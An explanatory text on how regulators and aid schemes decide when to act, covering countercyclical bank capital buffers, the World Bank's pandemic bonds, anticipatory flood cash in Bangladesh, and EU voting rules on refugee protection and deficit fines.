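Prompt corrective action takes effect only after a bank has lost capital. After the crisis of 2007–2008, regulators also wanted a rule that would work earlier, while banks were still making good profits. In 2010 the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors set international banking standards, introduced the *countercyclical capital buffer*. Banks build up this extra layer of capital during a credit boom, and the authorities release it in a slump so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

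Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion and must hold capital worth 12.5% of them, including a countercyclical buffer of 1.25%. It holds exactly €12.5 billion and loses €1.25 billion in a recession. If the requirement stays at 12.5%, the bank would have to shrink its risk-weighted assets to €90 billion, largely by lending less, to meet it again without new capital. If the authorities release the buffer, the requirement falls to 11.25%, which the bank still meets without shrinking.

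### The Basel guide

The main indicator for the buffer is the *credit-to-GDP gap*. To calculate it, officials add up all lending to households and non-financial companies, express it as a percentage of GDP, and subtract the long-term trend of that percentage. If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 140%, the gap is 10 percentage points. Officials estimate the trend with a statistical filter that gives more weight to recent years.

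The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out how to turn the gap into a suggested buffer, as a share of risk-weighted assets:

- If the gap is below 2 points, the buffer is zero.
- If the gap is between 2 and 10 points, the buffer is 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.
- If the gap is above 10 points, the buffer stays at 2.5%.

A gap of 6 points is halfway between the two thresholds, so the suggested buffer is 2.5% × 4/8, or 1.25%.

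The Committee chose this indicator after comparing several on past crises. Property and share prices often fell back towards their trends well before a crisis, so relying on them would have meant releasing the buffer too early. Relying on low bank losses would have meant setting large buffers too soon in an expansion. Because banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, the Committee wanted the gap to pass the lower threshold at least two or three years before a crisis. It also wanted the gap to stay below that threshold in normal times.

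The Committee's figures for Britain show how the guide would have worked there.

| Quarter | Gap (points) | Buffer under the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2004 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| Q4 2005 | 4.9 | 0.9% |
| Q1 2006 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| Q3 2006 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| Q3 2007 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| Q1 2009 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The guide would have given a useful warning in 2004, three years before the British banking crisis began in the third quarter of 2007. But the gap did not reach 10 points until the third quarter of 2006. With a year's notice, the full buffer would have come into force just as the crisis started.

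### Why regulators rejected an automatic rule

The last row of the table shows the main danger of an automatic rule. In early 2009 British banks were in deep trouble, but the gap was still widening, partly because GDP was shrinking. A rule that followed the gap mechanically would have kept the full buffer in place when banks most needed it to be released.

The guide would also have missed some crises altogether. Germany's gap averaged about −11 points in the year before its banking crisis began in 2007, so the guide would have suggested no buffer for loans there. The Committee attributes that crisis to banks' exposures abroad, which a measure of domestic credit does not include.

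The Committee therefore chose guided discretion. Policymakers weigh the suggested buffer against other economic data and qualitative assessments (European Central Bank, 2019). They may set a higher or lower buffer, but they must publish the suggested one and explain their decision. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) keeps this approach and still warns authorities not to rely mechanically on the gap.

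This flexibility lets officials depart from the guide for bad reasons as well as good ones. Banks know this, which brings back the problem of time inconsistency.

### Inaction bias and the record before 2020

The countercyclical buffer seems especially vulnerable to *inaction bias*, the tendency to delay when the drawbacks of acting are easier to see than the benefits. In a boom, banks are profitable and borrowers are happy, so an official who makes credit more expensive will annoy both. Credit also grows gradually, so there is rarely an obvious quarter in which to act.

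Few countries used the buffer in its first years. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, counted three that had set it above zero in 2015 and 14 by the first half of 2019, out of 55 with rules for using it. In the European Union, it averaged only 0.3% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2019, compared with 4.0% for all buffers combined, according to *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), a joint report by the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board. The United States had kept its buffer at zero since introducing it in 2013, according to Coelho and Restoy's *Capital buffers and the micro-macro nexus* (2024).

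Edge and Liang tested whether the decision depended on who was responsible for it. By 2017, 47 of the 58 countries in their sample had a financial stability committee, up from 12 before the crisis. These committees usually consisted of the central bank, the bank supervisor and the finance ministry. Many of the new ones could do little more than talk. The strongest group, 13 committees, had a legal basis, a chair, a voting procedure and some influence, such as the power to make another agency follow a recommendation or explain why it had not.

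The table gives the estimated chance that a country had its buffer above zero in a given year, with other conditions at their average.

| Type of committee | Average size | Two agencies | Five agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 21% | 50% | 12% |
| Weakest | 7% | 18% | 3% |

Countries with strong committees also responded more to risk. When credit growth was unusually high (one standard deviation above average for two years), the chance of a response rose from 21% to 50% with a strong committee, but only from 7% to 18% with a weak one. A large committee seems to be a disadvantage even when it has good powers, presumably because more agencies have to agree.

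The chance that a country used the buffer was 45–50% where the committee or the finance ministry set it, or the committee formally advised on it, but only 13–18% where the central bank or the bank supervisor was in charge. This is surprising because economists usually expect central banks to be better than politicians at accepting short-term costs. Edge and Liang suggest that a body new to the task has to set up a regular process for assessing risk and answer for the result, while a bank supervisor adds the buffer to its existing work. The evidence is limited, since finance ministries set the buffer in only four countries and committees in two. Countries hit hard in 2008 might also have been more willing both to create strong committees and to use the buffer, although the results held when Edge and Liang allowed for the cost of the crisis.

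### Whether officials were wrong to wait

Edge and Liang take no position on whether the countries that raised their buffers were right. The guide gave little reason to raise them, since the gap averaged −7.9 points where the buffer was above zero and −6.3 points where it was not. Most countries that left the buffer at zero were therefore following the guide, and those that departed from it were often the more active ones. Unless the guide was wrong, low use before 2020 is weak evidence of inaction bias.

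The credit-to-GDP gap may well have been misleading after 2008. The credit boom before the crisis had pushed up the trend in many countries, so for years afterwards even fast-growing credit could look low by comparison. The economist James Hamilton also criticises the statistical filter used to estimate the trend for creating patterns that are not in the data, though later researchers found his alternative no better. Others object that the gap tends to widen when output falls, as it did in Britain in 2009. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* argues that the gap is a robust single indicator across many countries and crises, and that some critics misunderstand its role. Both sides can be right, because an indicator with a good long-run record can still mislead for a decade after an exceptional boom.

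Later European decisions did not follow the guide either. *From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025) examined buffer rates in the European Union, Norway and Iceland from late 2014 to 2023. Neither the guide nor the extra indicators that the European Systemic Risk Board recommends explained the rates. Whether a country had decided to keep a buffer in normal times mattered most, and how it funded bank supervision had some influence.

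Döme and Sigmund also estimate that strict use of the guide would have raised European banks' capital requirements by about €289 billion by 2006, more than the €240 billion that EU governments later spent supporting financial institutions. This is the best argument for following the guide closely, but the comparison overstates the guide's benefit for several reasons. The Basel Committee had chosen the thresholds with that crisis in mind. Capital in one country's banks does not cover losses in another's, and the guide would have required none for domestic loans in Germany. Some banks could also have met the requirement with capital they already held. In Britain, even the guide's maximum buffer would have been too small. The Bank of England's analysis, cited in the Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024), suggests that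 the country would have needed a buffer of 3.5–5% in 2007 for its banks to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending.

### The releases of March 2020

No credit boom preceded the COVID-19 shock, so regulators could not have foreseen it from any measure of credit. In March 2020, most European countries that had a buffer in place lowered or released it. Raising the buffer had taken years of assessments and a year's notice, but a release takes effect at once and pleases both banks and borrowers. These quick decisions fit the theory of inaction bias, which predicts delay only when a decision has visible drawbacks.

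However, euro area authorities had little countercyclical buffer to release when the pandemic began. Relief measures freed about €140 billion of bank capital at that point, but only €12 billion of it came from this buffer.

It is hard to tell how much banks used this room to lend. Governments were guaranteeing business loans at the time and central banks were providing cheap money, so an increase in lending cannot be credited to the buffer alone. A theoretical model by Lang and Menno, cited by the Florence School of Banking and Finance, suggests that releasing one percentage point of capital in bad times could raise lending by up to 10%. At that upper limit, releasing the EU's average buffer of 0.3% would have raised lending by about 3%.

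Banks can be reluctant to use their buffers, much as officials are reluctant to use their plans. A bank may legally let its capital fall into its buffers, but it then faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. It may also worry that investors will think it weak or that its supervisor will object. The research that Döme and Sigmund review suggests that banks are more willing to keep lending when the authorities formally release a buffer than when they would have to fall below a requirement still in force. A release removes some of the stigma because it applies to every bank.

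A release can also have no effect if another authority tightens its own rules. Bank supervisors set extra requirements for individual banks, and in a downturn they tend to put the safety of each bank first. Coelho and Restoy point out that supervisors would cancel the countercyclical buffer's effect if they adjusted these requirements to offset every change in it. They propose dividing the buffer into a permanent part, which supervisors would count towards a bank's safety, and a part that varies with credit, which supervisors would ignore.

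### A buffer for normal times

The small size of the releases made the *positive neutral* buffer more popular. Under this approach, the authorities set the rate above zero when risks are neither low nor high, and raise it further if a boom develops. The Bank of England introduced this approach in 2016 and now has a neutral rate of 2%.

By January 2025, 17 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area had adopted some version of the positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer, according to the ECB/ESRB. Two of these, Denmark and Norway, start building the buffer early but have no fixed target. The IMF's *A Building Block Approach for Introducing a Positive Neutral Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2025) counted 23 countries with such systems by that December. Target rates in late 2024 ranged from 0.5% in Greece to 2% in Britain, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. The Philippines adopted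 the approach in May 2026, according to the Inquirer's *BSP to finally enforce tighter capital buffer rules on banks* (2026).

The response is then in place before any signal arrives, so nobody has to spot the boom. This also avoids much of the delay between a decision and its effect, which can be long. The Croatian National Bank's *Countercyclical capital buffer* records a decision on 30 September 2025 to raise the rate to 2% from 1 January 2027. In the invented river town, the equivalent would be to put up the flood barriers every autumn and leave them up until spring, whatever the gauge at the bridge reads.

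A permanent response makes sense if it is cheap and the signal is poor. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a shock each year, and a buffer already in place would avert a loss of 100. A permanent buffer averts an expected loss of 4 a year, so if it costs 1 a year, the expected net gain is 3. Now suppose officials raise the buffer only when they see a signal. If it is in place a quarter of the time, it costs a quarter as much, or 0.25 a year. But if the signal comes in time for only half the shocks, the buffer averts an expected loss of 2 a year, for a net gain of 1.75. The permanent buffer is better unless it costs more than about 2.7 a year.

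In the survey behind the ECB/ESRB report, 17 authorities thought a positive neutral buffer could help with inaction bias and uncertainty about risks. Only two countries gave inaction bias as a reason for adopting one, perhaps because most officials are reluctant to admit to it. Denmark was more open about the problem, and changed its approach in 2017 partly because its credit indicators rose too late and encouraged delay.

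Critics object that banks may lend less or charge more if they always have to hold extra capital. Supporters reply that this effect is small if banks build the buffer slowly while they are profitable. Other critics accept the need for capital that authorities can release but think the countercyclical buffer is the wrong tool. Italy uses a separate systemic risk buffer for shocks unrelated to credit, and believes EU law would need clarifying before it could use the countercyclical buffer for them. Spain had similar legal doubts, which it resolved by defining its "standard" conditions as a time of moderate risk, so that there is always some risk to justify the buffer.

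Some countries have avoided the extra cost by relabelling capital that banks already had to hold. The Philippine buffer is 1.5%, but the central bank lowered the minimum requirement from 6% to 4.5% at the same time, according to Context.ph's *Banks to build releasable capital buffer for crisis lending*. Banks have little reason to resist such a change. The authorities gain a buffer they can release, but banks are no better capitalised than before, and the amount they must hold in all conditions is smaller.

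Somebody still has to order banks to rebuild a positive neutral buffer after each release. Britain released its buffer in March 2020 and did not reach its neutral rate of 2% until July 2023. Some delay is useful, since banks may not lend the freed capital if they expect to need it again soon. But rebuilding raises banks' costs when the last crisis is over and no new one is in sight, so inaction bias can return.

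## Automatic payouts in disaster and pandemic finance

Capital buffers still depend on somebody deciding to raise them. Some disaster funds try to avoid this kind of decision by setting payment conditions in advance, so that they can pay as soon as measurements or forecasts meet them. One such scheme, the World Bank's pandemic insurance, paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that killed almost 2,300 people, and took more than four months to pay for COVID-19. But another, a United Nations scheme in Bangladesh, paid most of its recipients before the 2020 floods peaked in their villages.

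### Parametric triggers and basis risk

Ordinary insurance pays after an assessor has worked out what the policyholder lost. A *parametric trigger* releases money when a measured quantity, such as an earthquake's magnitude, reaches a set level, whatever the actual loss. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025), in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, estimate that schemes with these triggers can pay within days or weeks, while ordinary insurance typically takes months or years. A Caribbean insurance pool announced within hours of the 2010 Haiti earthquake that it would pay, according to the Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly*.

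The drawback of automatic payouts is *basis risk*, the chance that the payout does not match the actual harm. Suppose an insurer promises a river town $1 million whenever the gauge at the bridge passes three metres. If a tributary below the bridge floods the town while the gauge reads 2.5, the town gets nothing. It gets $1 million it does not need if the gauge reads 3.1 but the flood barriers hold. Lowering the threshold to 2.8 would make unneeded payouts more common and would still miss the tributary flood, because the gauge is in the wrong place to detect it.

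These mistakes are a missed alarm and a false alarm, but here the insurer pays for the false alarm, so it has a reason to bargain for strict conditions before it signs.

### The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility

Donors were slow to pay for the response to the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 and killed more than 11,000 people. The Center for Global Development cites WHO estimates that an effective response would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million one month after that. In 2016 the World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) to get money to the poorest countries sooner.

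The PEF had two parts. Its "cash window" held donors' money, which Australia, Germany and Japan could vote to spend on an outbreak. Its "insurance window" offered up to $425 million under parametric triggers. Most of this came from bonds that the World Bank sold in 2017. Investors put up $320 million for about three years and would lose some or all of it if an epidemic met the conditions. In return they received high interest, with premiums of 6.9% on the safer bonds and 11.5% on the riskier ones (Alloway 2020, *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped*). The other $105 million came from swaps, in effect insurance policies, with the reinsurers Munich Re and Swiss Re.

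| | Bonds | Swaps | Diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | $225m | $50m | Pandemic influenza and, for a sixth of the money, coronaviruses |
| Class B | $95m | $55m | Ebola and related viruses, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |

The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus, all of which had to hold:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
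- There were at least 250 cases, and laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the total.
- At least 250 people had died in countries eligible for World Bank lending or grants.
- At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
- Cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially, as calculated by AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling company.

A WHO emergency declaration was not among the conditions for a PEF insurance payout. If it had been the only condition, the money would have been due on 30 January 2020, 11 weeks before the insurance triggered. But Madhav and colleagues warn that linking money to a declaration could bias the body that makes it, especially if that body also receives the money, as WHO could under the PEF.

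### Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

The Congolese Ebola outbreak of 2018–2020 had killed 250 people by mid-December 2018. With that many deaths, Class B would have paid $45 million if at least 20 people had also died in a second country. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, criticised this rule in an article discussed in Naked Capitalism's *Even Larry Summers Denounces World Bank’s “PEF” Ebola Bonds That Enriched Investors* (2019), pointing out that WHO listed only one Ebola outbreak that spanned several countries and more than 30 that stayed within one. Uganda recorded only four deaths, in a family that had crossed the border for treatment, so the insurance never paid. The cash window, which allowed discretion, gave $50 million in 2019.

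The rule does fit the West African epidemic, which spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. When the bonds went on sale, the World Bank's Michael Bennett said that the PEF could have mobilised about $100 million by July 2014. According to Lincoln Daily News' *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks*, money on that scale actually began to arrive three months later, when deaths had risen tenfold. But a virus can travel hundreds of kilometres inside the Congo without crossing a border, so the number of countries affected is a poor measure of harm.

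Madhav and colleagues reply that the insurance was explicitly meant for epidemics in several countries, so people should have criticized that choice rather than the formula. They are right that the trigger worked as written, but the World Bank had encouraged people to expect more. Its president, Jim Yong Kim, said in 2017 that cash would go out "with the first case" of Ebola, which was never true of the insurance.

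### The payout for COVID-19

The insurance paid out for COVID-19, but slowly. The dates below come from the World Bank, Freethink's *Why aren’t the World Bank’s pandemic bonds helping fight COVID-19?*, Insurance Journal (2020) and the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020).

| 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 January | China passes 20 deaths |
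| 27 February | Iran becomes the second country to do so |
| 23 March | The 12-week waiting period ends |
| 31 March | Start of the two-week period in which growth meets the condition |
| 16 April | Date of AIR's report that all conditions are met |
| 27 April | The PEF's steering body divides the money among 64 countries |
| Mid-May | Countries begin to receive payouts |
| 30 September | All the money has been transferred |

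After Iran's 20th death, the waiting period delayed the payout by 25 days and the growth test by another 24. COVID-19 had killed almost 150,000 people by the time AIR confirmed that the trigger had been met. The payout was $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus. According to Artemis, which covers the market for such bonds, it drew on all of Class B and a sixth of Class A. Each country received about $3 million on average.

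The World Bank notes that the poorest countries had only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world's total, when the insurance triggered. By that measure the money came early in their epidemics, but countries with few laboratories report few cases. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, points out that those cases were already spread over 59 countries. The PEF's rules also barred countries from using the money to prepare before they had an outbreak, when it might have helped most.

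Meenan adds that the growth test used volatile case reports and might easily have failed if the numbers had been slightly different, in which case the insurance would have paid nothing for the worst pandemic in a century.

### Strict conditions and the price of cover

The main defence of the PEF is that strict conditions made the cover affordable. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, or about $36 million a year. If investors had charged only for their expected losses, that price would mean they expected to lose the full $425 million about once every 12 years. A trigger that paid twice as often would then have cost $72 million a year, or the same premium would have bought half the cover. Meenan thinks the growth test may have reduced premiums in this way, though he doubts that investors asked for it. The extra complexity may have given them an excuse to charge more.

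Investors also charge for uncertainty, and nobody had sold pandemic bonds like these before. Gunther Kraut of Munich Re told Alloway that the premiums were reasonable for a new product. Still, investors wanted far more of the bonds than the World Bank was selling, which suggests donors could have got somewhat looser payout conditions at the same price.

A stronger objection is that the World Bank did not need investors. The Center for Global Development found that the Bank's yearly spending had changed by more than $430 million in all but one of the previous nine years, so it could have absorbed the whole risk itself. The economist Lawrence Summers compared the scheme to "insuring my toaster". If the Bank had set aside its own money, it could have used a looser trigger without having to persuade investors to take on the risk. The payout eventually exceeded the premiums, but that does not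 show that the insurance was worth its price when it was bought.

The World Bank had planned to sell a revised version of the bonds around May 2020, according to KFF's summary of a *Financial Times* report. By July, after heavy criticism of the delay, it had "no plans for a PEF 2.0", and the existing cover expired that month. New bonds would probably have been more expensive. Investors like disaster bonds because hurricanes and earthquakes rarely coincide with falling markets, but COVID-19 hit the bonds and the markets at the same time.

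### Cash before the flood in Bangladesh

*Anticipatory action* is aid that agencies release in response to a forecast, before a disaster or its worst effects. In July 2020 the World Food Programme (WFP) tried it along the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh, using money already set aside in a United Nations emergency fund. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger with two stages, both based on a single gauging station.

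1. The readiness stage required a forecast, ten days ahead, of a more than 50% chance that the river's flow would exceed a one-in-five-year level for three days in a row. The forecast met this condition on 4 July, and WFP began telephoning families to check their details.
2. The activation stage used a five-day forecast, with a threshold 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. The forecast met it on 11 July, which committed WFP to paying.

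The first payments went out on 14 July, three days before the predicted peak at the gauge. WFP sent 23,434 households 4,500 taka each, or about $53 (Pople, *Anticipatory cash transfers in climate disaster response*). This was enough for about two weeks of food. On average the money arrived seven days before the water peaked locally, although one batch was not sent until 30 July. In the severe floods of 2019, cash from the same fund had arrived about 100 days after the peak.

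The two stages fit the cost-loss rule. Telephone calls cost little, so a less certain forecast is enough to justify them. By the time WFP had to commit the money, the forecast was more reliable and the lists were well under way.

WFP had time to hire only one mobile-payment company, bKash, so families without a working bKash account got nothing. Pople and colleagues could not run a randomised trial in an emergency, so they used these excluded families as a comparison group. They surveyed 6,803 households selected for the cash and 2,235 excluded ones by telephone 10 to 12 weeks later, and compared families in the same villages.

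Children had eaten three meals the day before in 80% of households in the excluded group, and the share was 4 percentage points higher among families selected for the cash. The selected families also had higher life satisfaction (2.4 on a ten-point scale, against 2.0), had lost slightly fewer assets, and were more likely to have moved livestock to safety before the flood (about 21%, against 17%). Adults' diets were not clearly better at that point, and borrowing was about the same in both groups.

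In a smaller survey five months after the payments, 29% of the excluded families recalled that an adult had gone a whole day without food during the flood. Families selected for the cash were 62% less likely to report this. At the time of the survey, adults in the selected families were eating better than adults in the excluded families, but the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared.

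These are useful gains for $53, but the study's design leaves some doubt. The families with working accounts were slightly better educated and may have differed in other ways that nobody measured before the flood. The cash may also have worked partly as a warning, since only 60% of the excluded families reported receiving one. Most importantly, the study compares early cash with no cash, so it does not test whether the same money would have helped as much a few weeks later.

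### Early cash against later cash

Newer trials compare early cash with later cash of the same value. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports on trials that randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to one or the other, with payments of $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh. In Bangladesh in 2024, the early payments began two days before the flood peaked. In Nepal in 2022, they began two days after the peak, even though a forecast triggered them. The later groups waited a month or more.

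Before the other groups were paid, the early groups ate slightly better (their food score was 2.4% higher) and were less depressed. These differences vanished once the others received their money. Christian and colleagues count this as an overall gain, since the early groups were better off for a time and no worse off afterwards. Humphrey and Kurtz (2026), in *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?*, accept that there was no trade-off but think the total gain may be modest. Both readings fit the data. A few weeks of better meals matter to a hungry family, but these trials provide little evidence that early cash changes a family's prospects.

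The effect of early payouts depends on what people can do with the money in time. In northeast Nigeria, *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* compared 725 households that received cash before a flood with 725 that received it afterwards. Early cash did not significantly change spending on food or other goods, but it led families to take more protective steps and invest more in productive assets. In Somalia, families who received $210 at once before a drought lost fewer livestock, while three payments of $70 did not significantly reduce losses, possibly because fodder or transport for a herd costs more than a single instalment.

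Droughts leave more time to act, but the right moment is less obvious. *The Earlier the Better?* reports that large early payments in Niger, triggered by satellite data, brought greater net benefits than the usual aid in the hungry season. Humphrey and Kurtz note that food security improved there, but they found no extra protection of livelihoods. Drought triggers in Chad were met in April and May 2026, and researchers are using the response for another randomised trial, described in *Cash, Crops and Climate*.

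Floods followed the triggers in the Nepal and Bangladesh studies, so those studies provide no evidence about false activations. Christian and colleagues also chose all recipients before the flood, so their comparison leaves out the main advantage of waiting, which is that agencies can see who was hit. Pople and colleagues argue that money sent before a flood that never comes still helps poor families. Suppose, for illustration, that a dollar is worth 1.5 to a family just before a flood, 1.2 afterwards and 1 in an ordinary month. Early payment then does more good per dollar if floods follow more than 40% of activations. If the money bought sandbags that are useless without a flood, the threshold would be 80%. Early cash can therefore be worthwhile with a much less reliable trigger than most other kinds of early aid need.

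### Why the two schemes performed differently

| | PEF insurance, COVID-19 | Bangladesh, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Reported cases and deaths | Forecast river flow and water level |
| Threshold | Several conditions at once, including a 12-week wait and a growth test | One for preparing and a stricter one for paying |
| Speed | Trigger confirmed 107 days after the official start of the outbreak, first money about a month later | First cash three days after the second stage |
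| Cost of a false alarm | Up to $195.84 million, borne by investors | About $1.2 million in cash, which still reaches poor families |
| Who could block payment | Nobody once AIR had confirmed the trigger, but the steering body had to divide the money | Nobody once the forecast had met the second stage |

The Bangladesh flood scheme and the PEF both took the decision to pay away from politicians, so automatic payment cannot explain the difference between them. The choice of indicator probably explains much of it. Floods in Bangladesh are easier to predict than epidemics because water takes days to arrive from upstream and the country has decades of river records, while the course of an epidemic depends on how people behave. The PEF also counted deaths. Like the famine thresholds used in Somalia, death counts confirm a disaster that has already happened.

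Epidemic financing can be designed to pay early, however. African Risk Capacity, an insurance scheme for African governments, has an epidemic policy for Senegal that Madhav and colleagues describe as designed to pay very early, on laboratory-confirmed cases of Ebola and similar viruses. The PEF's 12-week wait was a choice, probably encouraged by the way it was financed. Its investors could lose their money in a false alarm, whereas a false alarm in Bangladesh would only have meant that the United Nations fund gave money to poor people a little too readily.

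The comparison is somewhat unfair to the PEF, which was meant for rare, severe epidemics and had to cover several diseases in dozens of countries, while the Bangladesh scheme covered a single stretch of river. The Bangladesh trigger also didn't ensure that families received the money. Of the 40,000 households WFP had aimed to help, more than 16,000 got no early cash, mostly because they had no working account with the right company.

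## Who decides: activation votes, defaults and overrides

In both disaster schemes, the money was due once the conditions were met, and nobody could vote to withhold it. Most emergency powers still depend on a decision, so it matters who makes it and what happens if they do nothing. This decision rule is separate from the threshold. The invented river town could keep its threshold at three metres and still choose among four rules:

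- With a *single decision*, one official may act, as the mayor does now. If the mayor does nothing, nothing happens, and the mayor takes the blame for either kind of mistake.
- With a *vote to act*, the town council must approve the response. Nothing happens without a majority, and the councillors share the blame for delay so widely that each feels little of it.
- With a *vote to stop*, the response begins unless the council votes against it. Councillors who want to wait have to say so publicly, before they know whether the town will flood.
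- With *act or explain*, an official must either act or publish reasons for not acting, as under guided discretion over capital buffers. The official can still wait, but has to sign a document that an inquiry may later read.

Suppose the council has five members and needs four votes to pass anything. When a flood is coming, each councillor has a 60% chance of wanting the barriers up. When the river is about to fall again by itself, the chance is 20%. If the councillors judge independently, the town puts up its barriers this often:

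| Rule | Flood coming | No flood coming |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor decides alone, with the same chances | 60% | 20% |
| Four of five must vote to act | 34% | 0.7% |
| Barriers go up unless four of five vote to stop | 91% | 26% |

With the same people and the same information, the town responds to a third of real floods if councillors must vote to start the response, and to nine-tenths if it starts unless they vote to stop it. The second rule also produces far more false alarms, so it suits barriers better than evacuations. Real councillors influence one another, which would narrow the gap between the two rules.

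Officials don't always use a rule as written. The head of WHO can declare an emergency alone, but in January 2020 he waited for his committee to agree.

### Temporary protection in 2015 and 2022

After the wars in Yugoslavia and Kosovo, the European Union created an emergency procedure for refugees that requires a vote to activate. The Council of the EU's *Council Directive 2001/55/EC* (2001), known as the Temporary Protection Directive, lets governments protect a whole group without examining individual asylum claims. People in the group get residence permits, permission to work, help with housing, medical care and schooling for their children.

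The trigger is a "mass influx", which the directive defines as the arrival of "a large number of displaced persons" from a specific country or area, without setting a number. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must first propose activation. Member states' ministers in the Council must then approve it by a qualified majority, which today means at least 55% of the states with at least 65% of the population. A government may ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission only has to examine the request. Ministers must also judge whether protection is advisable, or whether aid closer to the crisis would be enough.

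In 2015 just over a million people reached Europe by sea, about half of them Syrians. The Commission never proposed activation, so no minister had to vote against it.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Commission sent ministers a proposal on 2 March, and they reached a political agreement the next day, according to a Council of the EU note (2022). They unanimously activated the directive on 4 March, eight days after the invasion, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Ukraine*.

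The wording was the same in 2015 and 2022, so it alone cannot explain why ministers acted only in 2022. It fitted 2015 a little less well, because the arrivals came from several countries. But Syrians alone made more than 360,000 first-time asylum applications in the EU that year, and ministers could have limited protection to them. The definition was vague enough that ministers could easily do nothing in 2015 and act quickly in 2022.

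The voting rule had not changed in substance either, and a qualified majority was attainable in 2015. That September, ministers voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other countries, over the objections of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Several governments then resisted carrying it out, and only about 35,000 people were moved under this and a related scheme. The Commission may well have concluded that winning another vote would achieve little.

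The pace of arrivals explains more. About a million people left Ukraine in the first week of the war, roughly as many as crossed the sea in all of 2015. The directive is meant particularly for arrivals too fast for asylum offices to handle. The slower arrivals of 2015 still overwhelmed offices in several countries, which should have been enough to activate it.

Ukrainians also received more sympathy. They were Europeans fleeing an invasion by a country that many EU governments feared, and most were women and children, because Ukraine barred most men of fighting age from leaving. But governments also had practical reasons to treat them differently. The Refugee Law Reader, a teaching guide to asylum law, lists member states' concern that temporary protection would be a "pull factor", attracting more people. Governments had less reason to worry about this in 2022, since most Ukrainians could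 already enter the EU without a visa. Poland and Hungary had opposed sharing out refugees in 2015, but in 2022 many refugees were arriving at their own borders. Sympathy and self-interest both favoured activation in 2022, and two cases are too few to separate their effects.

If the response had activated automatically at a threshold of, say, 300,000 people from one country in a year, with a vote needed to stop it, ministers would have had to decide about the Syrians. They might still have refused, but only with a qualified majority, and each government would have had to defend its vote.

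### Deficit rules before and after 2011

The EU has tried reversing a default in this way for its budget rules. A government whose deficit exceeds 3% of GDP can face an *excessive deficit procedure*. Ministers first declare that the deficit is excessive and recommend how to correct it. If the government does too little, they can find that it has taken "no effective action", and a country that uses the euro can then be fined. Originally, each step went ahead only if ministers voted for the Commission's recommendation. They had a reason to be lenient, because their own country might later face the same procedure.

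In November 2003 the European Commission asked ministers to find that France and Germany had done too little to reduce their deficits, and to demand further cuts. The proposals did not get the required majority, and ministers put both procedures on hold. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that ministers had no right to suspend the procedures in this way. But the Court could not annul their failure to reach a majority, because that was not a decision. When a response requires a vote to act, inaction is therefore hard to challenge in court.

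During the euro crisis, a 2011 regulation introduced *reverse qualified majority voting* for some sanctions on euro countries. A fine that the Commission recommends now takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. Under current voting rules, approving a fine in an ordinary vote would require support from states with at least 65% of the population, whereas states with just over 35% can generally block its rejection, even by abstaining. A finding that a country has not taken effective action still needs a majority in favour, because the EU treaty requires one.

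The first real test came in 2016. The Commission put off judging Spain and Portugal until after Spain's election in June. In July ministers found that neither country had taken effective action, which exposed them to fines of up to 0.2% of GDP, or about €2 billion for Spain. The Commission then recommended cancelling both fines, citing the difficult economy and the two governments' reforms. Under the reversed rule, ministers who wanted to punish Spain would have needed a qualified majority to override the Commission, so the rule ended up protecting the lenient decision.

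### How politics moved to an earlier stage

Reversing the default changed who could block a fine. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) summarises an earlier review by Commission staff, which found that reverse voting had increased the Commission's role and that the Commission "had refrained from proposing financial sanctions".

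One possible explanation is blame avoidance. In 2003 the Commission could recommend tough measures and leave ministers to take the blame for rejecting them. After 2011 its recommendation would almost certainly take effect, so any anger from the country concerned would fall on the Commission. Suppose under the old rule the Commission recommends fines in 80% of serious cases and ministers approve a quarter of those, so 20% of cases end in a fine. Under the new rule ministers let 95% of recommendations through, but a more cautious Commission recommends fines in only 10% of serious cases, so 9.5% end in a fine.

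The Commission was also open to political considerations. In May 2016 its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, explained its leniency towards France by saying "because it is France". The Commission had a sound economic reason for caution too, since a large fine makes a deficit worse.

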